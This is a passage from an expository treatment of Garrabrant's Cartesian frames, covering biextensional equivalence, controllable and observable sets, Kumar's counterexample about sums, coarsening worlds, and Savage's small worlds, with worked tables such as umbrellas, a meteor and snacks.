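and a similar argument works for columns. A longer round trip can therefore pick up harmless substitutions at each stage without ending anywhere worse than a duplicate of its starting point. Now suppose C and D are homotopy equivalent. Then Ĉ is equivalent to C, C to D, and D to its own collapse, so the two collapses are homotopy equivalent. Neither has duplicates, so they are isomorphic, which is the definition of biextensional equivalence. In the other direction, if the collapses are isomorphic, the chain runs from C to Ĉ, across to the collapse of D, and from there to D.

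When two frames are written out as tables, crossing out repeats takes a few seconds, whereas finding two morphisms and checking both round trips is tedious. The homotopy definition is more useful in proofs about frames in general, particularly because Garrabrant defines many later ideas through morphisms. For instance, he uses it to show that his ways of combining frames give equivalent results when the starting frames are equivalent.

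### Rischel's question

The proof involves arbitrary choices, since any member of a group can represent it. In a comment on Garrabrant's work, Eigil Rischel asked whether the collapse has a universal property, which would describe it through its relations to other frames and avoid such choices. A typical universal property gives one standard map from an object to its simplified version, and every map from that object to any simple object passes through the standard one in exactly one way. Rischel saw no obvious map between C and Ĉ in either direction. A map from C to Ĉ can naturally send each row to its group, but it must also send each group of columns back to a single column, and nothing about the frame favours one member of the group. A map from Ĉ to C must likewise choose a single row from each group.

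Rischel suggested treating rows and columns separately. Let R be the frame obtained from C by merging only duplicate rows. A natural morphism from C to R sends each row to its group and each column to itself, without requiring any choices. Now take any morphism from C to a frame D without duplicate rows. It must send duplicate rows to duplicate rows, and D has none, so it sends all the rows in a group to the same row of D. It therefore factors through R in exactly one way, which is the universal property Rischel wanted, for rows. Merging only the columns has the same property with the arrows reversed. Natural morphisms from C to R and from Ĉ to R then connect C and Ĉ in a zigzag.

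A reply conceded that Rischel might be right, but added that the collapse seemed to satisfy a definition that requires a morphism to exist but not to be unique. The argument for rows supports Rischel and agrees with earlier work on Chu spaces. Barr (1998), in *The separated extensional Chu category*, studies objects that meet both of his conditions and treats them as the overlap of two collections, each with one of these universal properties. He asks when the overlap keeps the algebra of the larger collection, including its duals. The answer to Rischel's question doesn't affect which frames are equivalent, since the proof works for any choice of representatives.

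### What equivalent frames share

Equivalent frames have the same image, because deleting a duplicate row or column never removes the last copy of a world. Their duals are also equivalent, because swapping rows and columns turns duplicate rows into duplicate columns and vice versa.

If two frames C and D are homotopy equivalent, their agents can also guarantee the same things. A set of worlds S is ensurable if some row lies wholly inside it. In *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, Garrabrant shows that C and D have the same ensurable sets, using the morphisms in both directions that the homotopy definition supplies. Suppose row a of C lies inside S, and let (g, h) be the morphism from C to D. For any column f of D, the world g(a) ⋆ f equals a · h(f), which is in S. So row g(a) of D also lies inside S, and D's agent can ensure anything C's agent can. The morphism from D to C gives the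 converse.

This argument requires only that the two morphisms exist, not that they satisfy the condition on round trips, so frames that are not equivalent can still agree on what is ensurable. The driver's frames with and without the forecast are an example. In both, she can guarantee a 5 by taking the highway. The seaside road lets her guarantee nothing more, because any set that contains all of that road's outcomes includes 5, so the highway ensures that set too. The two frames have different images because the forecast removes the possibility of a 1.

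Removing duplicate rows and columns also leaves observability unchanged. A set of worlds is observable if, for any two rows, some row matches the first when the world is in the set and the second when it is not. This test depends only on the entries of the rows, so if the matching row is removed as a duplicate, the identical row that remains can take its place. A duplicate column only repeats a check already made for another column.

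The collapse discards the labels and the number of copies of each row and column. Three indistinguishable ways of carrying an umbrella count as one, so the number of rows in an uncollapsed frame is a poor measure of how much freedom the agent has. The number of copies of a column also doesn't indicate how likely it is, although a modeller who assigned probabilities to the columns would have to add those of identical columns when merging them.

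Collapsing a frame too early can also lose distinctions a modeller will need. Suppose the driver knows only about the highway. Every cell is a 5, so the three weather columns are duplicates and the frame collapses to a single cell. When she discovers the seaside road, the weather starts to matter, but the collapsed frame no longer has separate columns for it. Equivalence depends only on what is currently in the frame, and two columns that match for every current option may differ for one the modeller adds later.

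### Thoughts, walks and bears

Garrabrant values the relation because it lets him commit less to the options being real and focus more on differences between worlds. If the line between agent and environment is only one way of looking at a situation, it would be odd to insist that two options are really different when they lead to the same world whatever the environment does.

His example is the agent with four options, one for each combination of colour and walk, now in an environment that is either safe or has bears. Suppose first that the worlds record everything:

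| | safe | bears |
|---|---|---|
| **green, home** | w0 | w1 |
| **green, walk** | w2 | w3 |
| **red, home** | w4 | w5 |
| **red, walk** | w6 | w7 |

Here w0 and w4 differ only in what the agent is thinking. All four rows are different, so the collapse leaves them alone. A modeller who doesn't care about the thoughts could choose less detailed worlds:

| | safe | bears |
|---|---|---|
| **green, home** | w8 | w9 |
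| **green, walk** | w10 | w11 |
| **red, home** | w8 | w9 |
| **red, walk** | w10 | w11 |

The row labels still include the colours, but the collapse has only two rows, one for staying at home and one for walking. The collapse preserves a difference inside the agent or in the environment only if W records it. Garrabrant doesn't need to treat the options as additional facts, because anything about the agent that matters, including its thoughts, can be part of the worlds.

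A drawback is that the choice of W determines which options count as different. Someone who thinks it matters whether a person helped a neighbour out of kindness or vanity has to use worlds that include the motive. Otherwise, if the neighbour gets the same help either way, the two choices count as one row. The equivalence relation doesn't determine whether the modeller should include the motive.

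Garrabrant gives another version in which the bears matter only if the agent goes for a walk. If the agent stays home, the world depends only on whether it thinks about green or red, which gives two possible worlds. If it walks, the world also depends on whether there are bears, which gives four more. This frame has repeated cells but no duplicate rows or columns. The two rows for staying home differ because the thoughts differ, and the two columns differ in the rows for walking.

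The three frames describe the same outing, but no two of them are biextensionally equivalent, because they have different images. Turning the first into the second requires merging worlds, such as w0 and w4 into w8, but biextensional collapse merges only rows and columns.

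## Reading off what the agent can control and observe

Hutter's model lists the agent's possible actions and perceptions. A Cartesian frame has neither list, so a modeller has to work out from the worlds in the table what the agent can affect and what it can respond to. Garrabrant's counterparts to actions and perceptions are "controllables" and "observables", each of which is a set of worlds. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, for example, the set of worlds with woolly mammoths stands for "mammoths exist", and an agent controls that set if it controls whether mammoths exist.

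### What the agent can guarantee

A set of worlds S is ensurable if some row lies wholly inside it, preventable if some row lies wholly outside it, and controllable if both hold:

$$\text{Ensure}(C) = \{S \subseteq W : \text{there is an } a \in A \text{ with } a \cdot e \in S \text{ for every } e \in E\}$$

$$\text{Prevent}(C) = \{S \subseteq W : \text{there is an } a \in A \text{ with } a \cdot e \notin S \text{ for every } e \in E\}$$

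$$\text{Ctrl}(C) = \text{Ensure}(C) \cap \text{Prevent}(C)$$

Marking every cell whose world belongs to a set shows whether the agent can ensure or prevent that set. The agent can ensure it if some row is fully marked, and can prevent it if some row has no marks. In the blind umbrella frame, the set {ur, us} means "the agent has an umbrella". Row u is fully marked and row n has no marks, so the agent controls whether it has an umbrella. For the set {ur, nr}, "it rains", each row has one marked and one unmarked cell, so the agent can neither ensure nor prevent rain.

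Listing all the ensurable sets is also easy, because an ensurable set stays ensurable when we add worlds to it. An agent that can guarantee mammoths can also guarantee "mammoths or cave bears". So we can start with the set of worlds in each row and add any others. The blind frame's rows give {ur, us} and {nr, ns}. Adding one world to either gives the four sets of three worlds, and adding two gives W, for a total of seven ensurable sets.

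This also means the modeller doesn't have to choose whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words. Suppose W records both, and a certain movement always produces the word "yes". Then every world with the movement also has the word, so a speaker who can ensure the movement can ensure the word too.

Preventable sets work the other way round, so removing worlds from one leaves it preventable. Adding or removing worlds can make a controllable set uncontrollable. The blind agent controls {ur, us} but not {ur, us, nr}, because preventing the larger set would require a row containing only ns. It doesn't control {ur} either, because no row contains only ur. But an agent that controls a set also controls its complement (the worlds outside it), because ensuring either one is the same as preventing the other.

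A controllable set contains every world in one row and none in another, so a frame with at least one column has a controllable set only if two of its rows share no worlds. In the blind frame, rows u and n share no worlds, and they give exactly two controllable sets, {ur, us} and {nr, ns}.

When the person can see the weather, the rows u ↔ r and u ↔ s form a second such pair. This makes {ur, ns}, "the umbrella matches the rain", and {nr, us}, "the umbrella matches the sun", controllable too, for a total of four controllable sets. There are no others, because any other two rows share a world, as u and u ↔ r share ur. The person still can't control the weather, but can control whether the umbrella matches it.

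### The meteor

Adding the meteor column removes all of the agent's controllables. Every row now contains m, so any set the agent can ensure must contain m, and any set it can prevent must exclude it. No set can therefore be both ensured and prevented. The agent still has the same four policies, and all of them still work in rain and sun.

The agent still has nine ensurable sets. One is {ur, us, m}, which means "if there is no meteor, the agent has an umbrella". *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* therefore suggests that a modeller could count ensurables, rather than controllables, as outputs. This would avoid the odd result that an agent whose existence is uncertain has no outputs. Garrabrant keeps the emphasis on controllables because they have other convenient properties.

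His other remedy is to assume that there is no meteor. Garrabrant and colleagues define an operation for this, called Assume, which keeps every row of a frame but only the columns we choose. Without the meteor column, {ur, us} is controllable again.

The agent also controls nothing in any other frame where a column has the same world in every row. Any real agent might never have existed, so a modeller who always included a column for that possibility would conclude that nobody controls anything. Statements about control in this theory therefore depend on which columns the modeller has left out, so it helps to list them.

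### What the agent can respond to

Observing is defined by what the agent can do with the information. Garrabrant's test is whether the agent can carry out any policy of the form "if S, do this, and otherwise do that". For two rows a₀ and a₁, write if(S, a₀, a₁) for the set of rows that copy a₀ when the world is in S and copy a₁ when it is not:

$$a \in \text{if}(S, a_0, a_1) \iff \text{for every } e \in E: \; a \cdot e = \begin{cases} a_0 \cdot e & \text{if } a \cdot e \in S \\ a_1 \cdot e & \text{if } a \cdot e \notin S \end{cases}$$

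The set S is observable if, for every choice of a₀ and a₁, if(S, a₀, a₁) contains at least one row. Obs(C) is the collection of all observable sets. The condition concerns a · e, the world that the conditional policy itself produces, and most of what follows depends on this detail.

The check goes through the rows in pairs. Order matters, because "u if it rains, otherwise n" differs from "n if it rains, otherwise u". In the frame with the window, four of the pairs for S = {ur, nr}, "it rains", look like this:

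| copy this in the rain | copy this in the sun | entries needed | row |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | n | ur, ns | u ↔ r |
| n | u | nr, us | u ↔ s |
| u ↔ r | u ↔ s | ur, us | u |
| u ↔ s | u ↔ r | nr, ns | n |

For the other eight pairs of different rows, the row needed is one of the two in the pair. For a row paired with itself, it is that same row. The frame therefore contains the row needed for every pair, so rain is observable.

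The agent in the blind frame can't observe whether it rains. Copying u in the rain and n in the sun would require a row with the entries ur and ns, and the frame has no such row. The blind agent observes only the empty set and W, which every agent observes. The required policy for W is a₀, because the world is always in W, and the required policy for the empty set is a₁, because the world is never in the empty set.

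The agent in this definition observes whether something is true or false, and it has to be right in every column. Garrabrant mentions a more general notion in which an agent distinguishes two sets that don't overlap, and can copy either of the two rows in worlds outside both. For example, someone might tell a storm from sunshine but mistake drizzle for either. That person distinguishes storms from sunshine without observing either one in the strict sense. Garrabrant works with the simpler, strict definition.

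### Columns cannot straddle an observable set

Some sets would fail the test no matter which rows were added to the frame. In the blind frame, take S = {ur, us}, "the agent has an umbrella", and try the policy "copy n if I have an umbrella, and copy u if I don't". No entry in the rain column can satisfy this policy. If the agent has an umbrella there, the row must copy n, where the agent doesn't have one, and if the agent has no umbrella, the row must copy u, where the agent does.

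The general result is a lemma: if S is observable, every column lies either wholly inside S or wholly outside it.

To prove it, suppose S is observable but some column e contains worlds of both kinds. Then some row a₀ has a₀ · e in S, and some row a₁ has a₁ · e outside S. Since S is observable, there is a row a that matches a₁ when the world is in S and a₀ when it isn't. If the world a · e is in S, it equals a₁ · e, which is outside S. If it is outside S, it equals a₀ · e, which is in S. Both cases are contradictions, so no such column exists.

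Looking for split columns is a good first check for observability, because it is quicker than going through pairs of rows. The four umbrella worlds have 16 subsets. In both the blind frame and the frame with the window, only four of these avoid splitting a column: the empty set, {ur, nr}, {us, ns} and W. The person at the window observes all four, but the blind agent observes only two. Avoiding a split is therefore necessary but not sufficient, so a set that passes still needs the check by pairs.

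The meteor frame has three columns and so eight candidates, one for each subset of the columns. All eight are observable, including {m}, so the agent "observes" whether the meteor strikes even though it is never born if the meteor does strike. The definition allows this because all the rows agree in the meteor column, so the agent can follow "copy a₀ if there is a meteor, otherwise a₁" by following a₁.

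### Nothing is both controllable and observable

The lemma leads directly to what *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* calls its first interesting result. In a frame with at least one column, no set of worlds is both controllable and observable:

$$E \neq \varnothing \implies \text{Ctrl}(C) \cap \text{Obs}(C) = \varnothing$$

Suppose S is controllable. Then one row lies wholly inside S and another wholly outside it. Every column crosses both rows, so it contains one world in S and one outside it. By the lemma, S is not observable.

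The argument requires at least one column. If a frame has rows but no columns, every row satisfies every condition, because there are no cells to violate it. Every set is then both controllable and observable. *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* proves a slightly stronger version of the theorem, in which these frames, the ones equivalent to ⊤, are the only exceptions. The null frame has no columns either, but it also has no rows, so its agent can't ensure anything.

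The lemma rules out more than the theorem does. A set is observable only if, within each column, the agent's choice makes no difference to whether the outcome is in the set. In the frame for calling a coin toss, the agent can't guarantee a win or a loss, so it doesn't control whether it wins. But each column contains one win and one loss, so it doesn't observe whether it wins either.

A similar argument applies to sets that are ensurable without being controllable. If S is ensurable and observable, it is inevitable, meaning that every world in the matrix belongs to S. Every column contains a world from the row that ensures S, and that world is in S. By the lemma, the rest of the column is in S too.

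The converse also holds if the frame has at least one row. If every world in the matrix is in S, then every row ensures S, and the policy "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁" is just a₀. So if an agent can both guarantee a fact and condition its choices on it, the agent has no influence over that fact.

Garrabrant also sees a hint of time in the theorem, because what an agent observes seems to come "before" what it controls. He later turns this idea into a definition.

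### The all-seeing bystander

The bystander to the umbrella story has one row and no influence, yet by this definition observes everything. With a single row, a₀ and a₁ are always that row, so it implements every conditional policy. The all-powerful agent has one column and chooses the world. For any set containing some but not all of the four worlds, this column has entries both inside and outside the set, so the agent observes only the empty set and W.

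| Frame | Subsets of W | Ensurable | Controllable | Observable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 16 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Window | 16 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Window and meteor | 32 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| Bystander | 16 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| All-powerful | 16 | 15 | 14 | 2 |

An agent with only one option passes every test of what it can observe, because it has no choices to condition. An agent with too much power fails because it can falsify the condition it is meant to respond to. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* acknowledges that this looks backwards, since one might expect an all-powerful agent to see everything and a powerless one to see nothing. Garrabrant answers that the theory is about choices, and its closest thing to an input is whatever the agent can condition its choices on. He contrasts this kind of observation with an action such as turning on the Weather Channel.

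A person who switches on a lamp and looks at it sees that the lamp is on, but "the lamp is on" is not observable in Garrabrant's sense. If it were, the person could follow the contradictory policy "leave the lamp off if it is on, and turn it on if it is off".

The definition is coherent, but the word "observable" is misleading outside it. If a prisoner in a locked room has only one option with or without a window, being able to see the rain adds no observables. Modeling what an agent knows or perceives requires a different concept.

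It also follows that an agent can lose observables by gaining options. Suppose someone always carries an umbrella and has only the row u. This person observes all 16 sets. Adding the option n produces the blind frame, which has two observables. Adding the two conditional policies as well produces the frame with the window, which has four. Adding rows never removes ensurable, preventable or controllable sets, however.

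If the modeller removes columns, ruling out some of the ways the environment could be, the agent keeps all its ensurables, controllables and observables, and may gain more. A row that lies inside S still does when it has fewer cells, and a row that matches the correct one of two other rows in every column still does so in the columns that remain.

### Combining observations

If an agent observes both S and T, it also observes "not S", "S or T" and "S and T". The "not S" case follows from swapping a₀ and a₁ in the definition.

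The proof for "S or T" takes two steps. Given rows a₀ and a₁, first find a row b that copies a₀ when the world is in S and a₁ when it isn't. Such a row exists because S is observable. Then use the observability of T to find a row a that copies a₀ when the world is in T and b when it isn't. For any column e:

- If a · e is in T, then a · e = a₀ · e, as required.
- If a · e is in S but not in T, then a · e = b · e. So b · e is in S, which means b · e = a₀ · e, as required.
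- If a · e is in neither set, then a · e = b · e again. This time b · e is outside S, so b · e = a₁ · e, as required.

So a copies a₀ when the world is in S or T, and a₁ otherwise. The "S and T" case follows from the "not" and "or" cases, because "S and T" is the same as "not (not S or not T)".

When W is finite, a partition of W describes all the observables. In the meteor frame, its pieces are {ur, nr}, {us, ns} and {m}, and the 2³ = 8 observable sets are the unions of these pieces. Models with sensory inputs usually separate the raw data from what the agent can infer from it. But observables in a Cartesian frame include everything that follows logically from the agent's observations, so the theory describes an agent that draws every such conclusion.

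### Ensurability as a map

*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* restates these definitions using morphisms. Recall that 1_S is the frame of a bystander, with a single row b that lists the worlds in S. The restatement is:

$$S \in \text{Ensure}(C) \iff \text{there is a morphism } 1_S \to C$$

A morphism from 1_S to C consists of a function g, which picks out one row of C, and a function h, which sends each column e of C to a world in S. The only row of 1_S, b, lists the worlds in S, so the morphism condition reduces to g(b) · e = h(e). Every entry in row g(b) is therefore in S, so C's agent can ensure S. Conversely, if every entry in row a of C is in S, setting g(b) = a and h(e) = a · e gives a morphism.

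Each row whose outcomes all lie in S gives a separate morphism from 1_S. In the frame with the window, if S = {ur, us, nr}, there are two such morphisms, one for u and one for u ↔ s. Garrabrant interprets such a morphism as an interface that lets a powerless bystander, who has been promised an outcome in S, play C's game.

The restatement gives a one-line proof of the earlier result that if there is a morphism from C to D, D's agent can ensure everything that C's agent can. Composing a morphism from 1_S to C with one from C to D gives a morphism from 1_S to D. Garrabrant therefore takes a morphism from C to D to mean that D is at least as strong as C.

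In a review posted under *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Ben Pace valued the theory for making "more agency" and "less agency" precise in terms of what an agent can force to be true. Ensurables support that reading, but they don't rank every pair of agents. The person in the blind frame can ensure having an umbrella and the weather can ensure rain, but neither can ensure what the other can.

The same fact helps show that a morphism doesn't exist. In a comment on the post, Rob Bensinger tried to list every frame with a morphism to a two-by-two frame that has a different world in each cell, and he included the frame's dual. Garrabrant replied that the dual didn't belong on the list because it had ensurables that the original lacked. For example, the dual of the blind umbrella frame can ensure {ur, nr}, "it rains", but the blind frame can't, so there is no morphism from the dual to the blind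 frame.

In any frame, if the agent can ensure S, the environment can't prevent it, because the row that ensures S and the column that prevents it would meet in a cell whose world was both inside and outside S. But sometimes neither side can force the outcome, as in the coin-toss frame, where the agent can't ensure a win and the coin can't prevent one.

Preventing S means ensuring its complement, so S is preventable if there is a morphism to C from the bystander frame for the worlds outside S. For controllability, Garrabrant joins the two bystander frames into one frame, 2_S:

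$$2_S = 1_S \oplus 1_{W \setminus S}, \qquad S \in \text{Ctrl}(C) \iff \text{there is a morphism } 2_S \to C$$

The sign ⊕ stands for the sum of two frames, in which the agent chooses which of two games to play and the environment has to be ready for either. For S = {ur, us}, the result is:

| | ur, nr | ur, ns | us, nr | us, ns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **choose S** | ur | ur | us | us |
| **choose not S** | nr | ns | nr | ns |

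The agent decides whether it has an umbrella, and each column fixes one world for each decision. There is a morphism from this frame to the blind umbrella frame that sends the two rows to u and n, and sends rain back to the first column and sun back to the last. It does not use the two middle columns, in which the weather depends on the umbrella.

The restatement of observability is less simple. It splits the agent into one that acts when S holds and another that acts when it doesn't, and relies on an operation called the product.

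### Kumar's counterexample

Sums let an agent combine the abilities of two frames. If neither frame is null, the agent of C ⊕ D can ensure exactly the sets that C's agent or D's agent can ensure:

$$\text{Ensure}(C \oplus D) = \text{Ensure}(C) \cup \text{Ensure}(D)$$

When *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* first appeared, it made the same claim about controllables. Ramana Kumar posted a counterexample in the comments, using two worlds, x and y, and two small frames:

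| C | e1 | e2 |
|---|---|---|
| **a1** | y | x |
| **a2** | x | x |

| D | f1 | f2 |
|---|---|---|
| **b1** | x | y |
| **b2** | y | y |

C's agent can ensure {x} by choosing a2. No row of C contains only y, so the agent can't prevent {x} or ensure {y}, and therefore controls neither. The empty set and W are never controllable in a frame with columns, so C has no controllables. D is C with x and y exchanged, so it has none either.

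To form the sum, put all four rows in one table and make a column for each pair of columns from C and D. The rows from C depend only on the first member of the pair, and the rows from D only on the second:

| C ⊕ D | e1, f1 | e1, f2 | e2, f1 | e2, f2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | y | y | x | x |
| **a2** | x | x | x | x |
| **b1** | x | y | x | y |
| **b2** | y | y | y | y |

Row a2 is all x and row b2 is all y, so the new agent controls both {x} and {y}. The union of the two original collections of controllables is empty, so the claim is false.

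The mistake is easy to make because the claim holds for ensurables and preventables separately. But controlling a set requires being able both to ensure it and to prevent it, and the agent of a sum can get one ability from each frame. Here it ensures {x} by choosing an option from C and prevents {x} by choosing one from D.

Garrabrant's definition of 2_S gives an even smaller counterexample. Let S be {x}. The frames 1_S and 1_{W∖S} each have one row and one cell, so neither agent controls anything. Their sum has one row containing x and another containing y, so its agent controls S, which is the purpose of the construction.

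Garrabrant agreed with Kumar that the claim was wrong and deleted it. He blamed the mistake on the danger of "trivial" proofs, and said that early versions of the theory had dealt only with ensurables and that controllables became the focus much later. He thought the error was self-contained. The post now notes that controllables have no corresponding result for sums. The theorem that nothing is both controllable and observable doesn't depend on the deleted claim.

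A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument, would have caught the mistake. One reader of Garrabrant's work has encoded an example from it in Avalog, an experimental automated theorem prover, and suggested that Avalog might be used to check proofs about Cartesian frames. The encoding is very basic and does not cover the theorems.

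## Changing the level of detail

The walk-and-bears example used one set of worlds that recorded the agent's thoughts and another that left them out. In *Functors and Coarse Worlds*, Garrabrant describes how to get from the detailed table to the simpler one. The modeller picks a second set of worlds, V, and a function p from W to V, and then replaces the world in each cell with the one that p sends it to:

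$$p^\circ(A, E, \cdot) = (A, E, \star), \qquad a \star e = p(a \cdot e)$$

The rows and columns stay as they were. In the bears example, p sends both w0 and w4 to w8.

If every member of V comes from at least one world in W, then V is a coarse version of W, and each coarse world stands for a group of detailed ones. Garrabrant and colleagues picture W as a plane divided into neighbourhoods, each of which is a coarse world. A statement is true at a coarse world if it is true throughout the neighbourhood, and undecided if it is true in only part of it. For instance, if p keeps only the weather, the coarse world "rain" doesn't determine whether anyone has an umbrella.

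Relabelling also preserves morphisms. A morphism requires two lookups to give the same world, and p sends that world to a single coarse world, so the lookups still agree. It follows that equivalent frames stay equivalent. Frames that were different can become equivalent too. With only the weather recorded, every row of the blind umbrella frame reads "rain, sun", and so does every row of the frame with the window. Both collapse to the single row of a bystander. (The word "functor" in the post's title is the mathematical term for a map that carries objects and the morphisms between them in this way.)

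### Apples, oranges and chocolate

Coarse worlds can be numbers. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which an agent may ask for chocolate or not, and gets an apple (a), an orange (o) or chocolate (c). The columns are the foods in stock:

| | oranges | apples | oranges, chocolate | apples, chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ask for chocolate** | o | a | c | c |
| **don't ask** | o | a | o | a |

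No two rows or columns match, so the table can't shrink as it stands. Now suppose the agent enjoys either fruit at level 2 and chocolate at level 3. The function p sends a and o to 2, and c to 3:

| | oranges | apples | oranges, chocolate | apples, chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ask for chocolate** | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **don't ask** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first two columns are now duplicates, and so are the last two. Merging them (the biextensional collapse) leaves:

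| | fruit only | fruit and chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| **ask for chocolate** | 2 | 3 |
| **don't ask** | 2 | 2 |

The kind of fruit has disappeared, first from the cells and then from the columns. We can also now easily see that asking for chocolate never does worse than not asking.

### Control survives

A set S of detailed worlds matches a set T of coarse worlds if S contains exactly the worlds that p sends to members of T. If p keeps only the weather, {ur, nr} matches {rain}. The set {ur, us}, "the agent has an umbrella", matches no set of coarse worlds, because the coarse worlds contain no information about umbrellas.

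If S and T match, the cells that belong to S in the detailed table are in the same positions as the cells that belong to T in the coarse one. Whether an agent can ensure or prevent a set depends only on those positions, so the agent controls S in the detailed description if and only if it controls T in the coarse one.

Without a match, only part of this holds. If the agent can ensure S, it can still ensure the set of coarse worlds that p produces from S, but it may not control that set even if it controls S. For example, the person in the blind frame controls {ur, us}, but p turns that set into {rain, sun}, which contains every coarse world, so nobody can prevent it.

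### Observation depends on the description

Observability carries over in one direction only. If a set is observable in the detailed frame, its match is observable in the coarse frame, because a row that copies two others in the right places still copies them after relabelling. The converse fails, and a two-by-two table is enough to show it:

| | e1 | e2 |
|---|---|---|
| **a1** | x1 | y1 |
| **a2** | x2 | y2 |

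Let S = {x1, x2}. Following "copy a1 if S, otherwise copy a2" would take a row that reads x1, y2. There isn't one, so S is not observable. Now merge y1 and y2 into a single coarse world y:

| | e1 | e2 |
|---|---|---|
| **a1** | x1 | y |
| **a2** | x2 | y |

The required row is now x1, y, which is a1. For the opposite policy, it is x2, y, which is a2. S has become observable, although the agent has gained no options.

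This is the blind umbrella frame with different letters. If we leave umbrellas out of the description of sunny worlds, a person who can't see the weather "observes" whether it rains. As with the meteor, the agent's choice makes no difference in the second column.

Coarsening can supply a missing row in this way, but it can't make a set observable if the set splits a column. The same cells remain inside and outside the set, so the column remains split. A fact the agent controls therefore never becomes observable through a coarser description that still records the fact.

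Garrabrant's own example is less degenerate, because the agent's choice matters in both columns. An AI receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. It has six strategies. The worlds record whether the number was prime (shown here by the column), whether the answer was right, and whether the AI became hot from using a lot of energy:

| | prime | not prime |
|---|---|---|
| **compute, answer correctly** | right, hot | right, hot |
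| **compute, answer incorrectly** | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |
| **say "prime" without thinking** | right, cool | wrong, cool |
| **say "not prime" without thinking** | wrong, cool | right, cool |
| **waste energy, say "prime"** | right, hot | wrong, hot |
| **waste energy, say "not prime"** | wrong, hot | right, hot |

Deleting the temperature leaves four different rows, one for each combination of right and wrong in the two columns. The table then already contains any mixture of two rows, so the AI observes whether the number is prime.

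When the description includes temperature, primality is not observable. Two of the strategies involve no thinking, and an agent that followed the first for primes and the second for other numbers would always be right and stay cool, but no row does that. Each column contains four different worlds, so observability would require 4 × 4 = 16 rows, and the table has six. Without the two cool strategies, primality is observable even in the detailed description, because the other four rows contain every combination of the remaining worlds.

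In Garrabrant's interpretation, an agent follows the conditional policy "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁" if, in worlds where S holds, it is indistinguishable from an agent that always does a₀, and in all other worlds, from one that always does a₁. But an agent that checks whether S holds differs internally from one that doesn't check. S is therefore observable only at a level of description that leaves out this difference. What an agent observes depends on the level of detail as well as on the agent and the fact.

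The umbrella example depends on the level of detail in the same way. In the frame with the window, looking outside leaves no trace in the worlds. If the worlds also included whether the person looked, and not looking were an option, no row would combine "take it without looking" in the rain with "leave it without looking" in the sun, so rain would no longer be observable. Real eyes, brains and instruments change physically when they register something, so at a fine enough level of description, a real agent that could have skipped the check probably observes very little. The definition is useful only when the worlds are coarse enough to leave out the physical changes that observation causes.

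Garrabrant sees this as similar to an agent learning something at a particular time, and *Category-theory-first approaches* raises the possibility of unifying the two. One obstacle is that his construction for time keeps a frame's image the same, while coarsening replaces the worlds.

### Adding detail back

A single function, p, maps the detailed worlds in W to the coarse worlds in V. In the other direction, each coarse world could map to any detailed world in its group. If there are four coarse worlds and each stands for ten detailed ones, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 ways to choose a detailed world for every coarse one, and the coarse frame gives no basis for preferring any of them.

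Garrabrant doesn't pick one. He puts the candidates in a frame C = (V, E, ·) over W, whose rows are the coarse worlds and whose columns are ways of filling in the detail. For the snacks, a 2 could be an apple or an orange, and a 3 has to be chocolate:

| | apples today | oranges today |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | a | o |
| **3** | c | c |

To refine a coarse frame (B, F, ⋆), look up the coarse world in its table, then use that world as a row of C:

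$$C^\circ(B, F, \star) = (B,\ F \times E,\ \diamond), \qquad b \diamond (f, e) = (b \star f) \cdot e$$

The agent's options are still B. Each new column pairs an old column with a way of filling in the detail, so the environment supplies all the extra information. Applied to the collapsed snack table, the construction gives:

| | fruit only, apples | fruit only, oranges | both, apples | both, oranges |
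|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ask for chocolate** | a | o | c | c |
| **don't ask** | a | o | a | o |

This is the original table with its columns in a different order. Nothing else changed because the environment already determined the fruit.

The blind umbrella frame doesn't come back. Merge us and ns into "sunny", then refine. The environment now picks which of the two a sunny day becomes, and after merging duplicate columns the result is:

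| | rain | sun, with umbrella | sun, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| **u** | ur | us | ns |
| **n** | nr | us | ns |

The person no longer has any control over the umbrella on sunny days. In general, if two rows have the same coarse world in some column, the construction gives them the same detailed world in that column. A modeller who believes the agent influences the missing detail has to add that influence back manually.

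*Functors and Coarse Worlds* proves that the opposite order, refining a coarse frame and then coarsening it, returns the same frame apart from duplicate columns if C contains every way of choosing a detailed world from each group. The construction is also used to define subagents.

### Savage's small worlds

Decision theorists faced the problem of choosing a level of detail long before Cartesian frames. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, says that a person who took "look before you leap" to its limit would have to choose one policy for the rest of their life, covering every contingency. He calls this "utterly ridiculous", since nobody can plan even a picnic that way. People instead isolate a small world, which leaves out some of the distinctions between states of a larger one. In one example, the larger world is a dozen eggs, each either good or rotten, and the small world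 is the only brown egg among them. The small-world state "the brown egg is rotten" then corresponds to 2¹¹ = 2,048 states of the larger world.

The level of detail also affects what counts as a consequence. Savage's character Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep his thousand dollars. It is natural to treat each option as a sure consequence in the small world, but each is really an act with uncertain results in the larger one, which Savage calls the grand world. The convertible is worth much more if Jones gets his long vacation somewhere warm, and either car is a mistake if someone in his family falls ill.

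He then works out when a small world can mislead. Let B be an event, P(B) its probability in the grand world, and g and h two prizes, with h the better. Even if Jones's choices in the small world satisfy all of Savage's axioms, the probability that they seem to reveal is

$$Q(B) = P(B) \times \frac{\text{average advantage of } h \text{ over } g \text{ when } B \text{ happens}}{\text{average advantage of } h \text{ over } g}$$

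Suppose the vacation has a probability of ½, and the convertible is worth 3 units more than no car if the vacation happens and 1 unit more if it doesn't. The average advantage is 2, so Q(B) = ½ × 3/2 = ¾, and Jones bets as though the probability of the vacation were ¾ rather than ½.

Combining the true probability with the small world's values can lead to practical errors. For example, one lottery ticket wins a convertible if the vacation happens, and another wins one if it doesn't. Valuing the car at its average of 2 makes each ticket worth 1, but in the grand world the first is worth 1.5 and the second 0.5.

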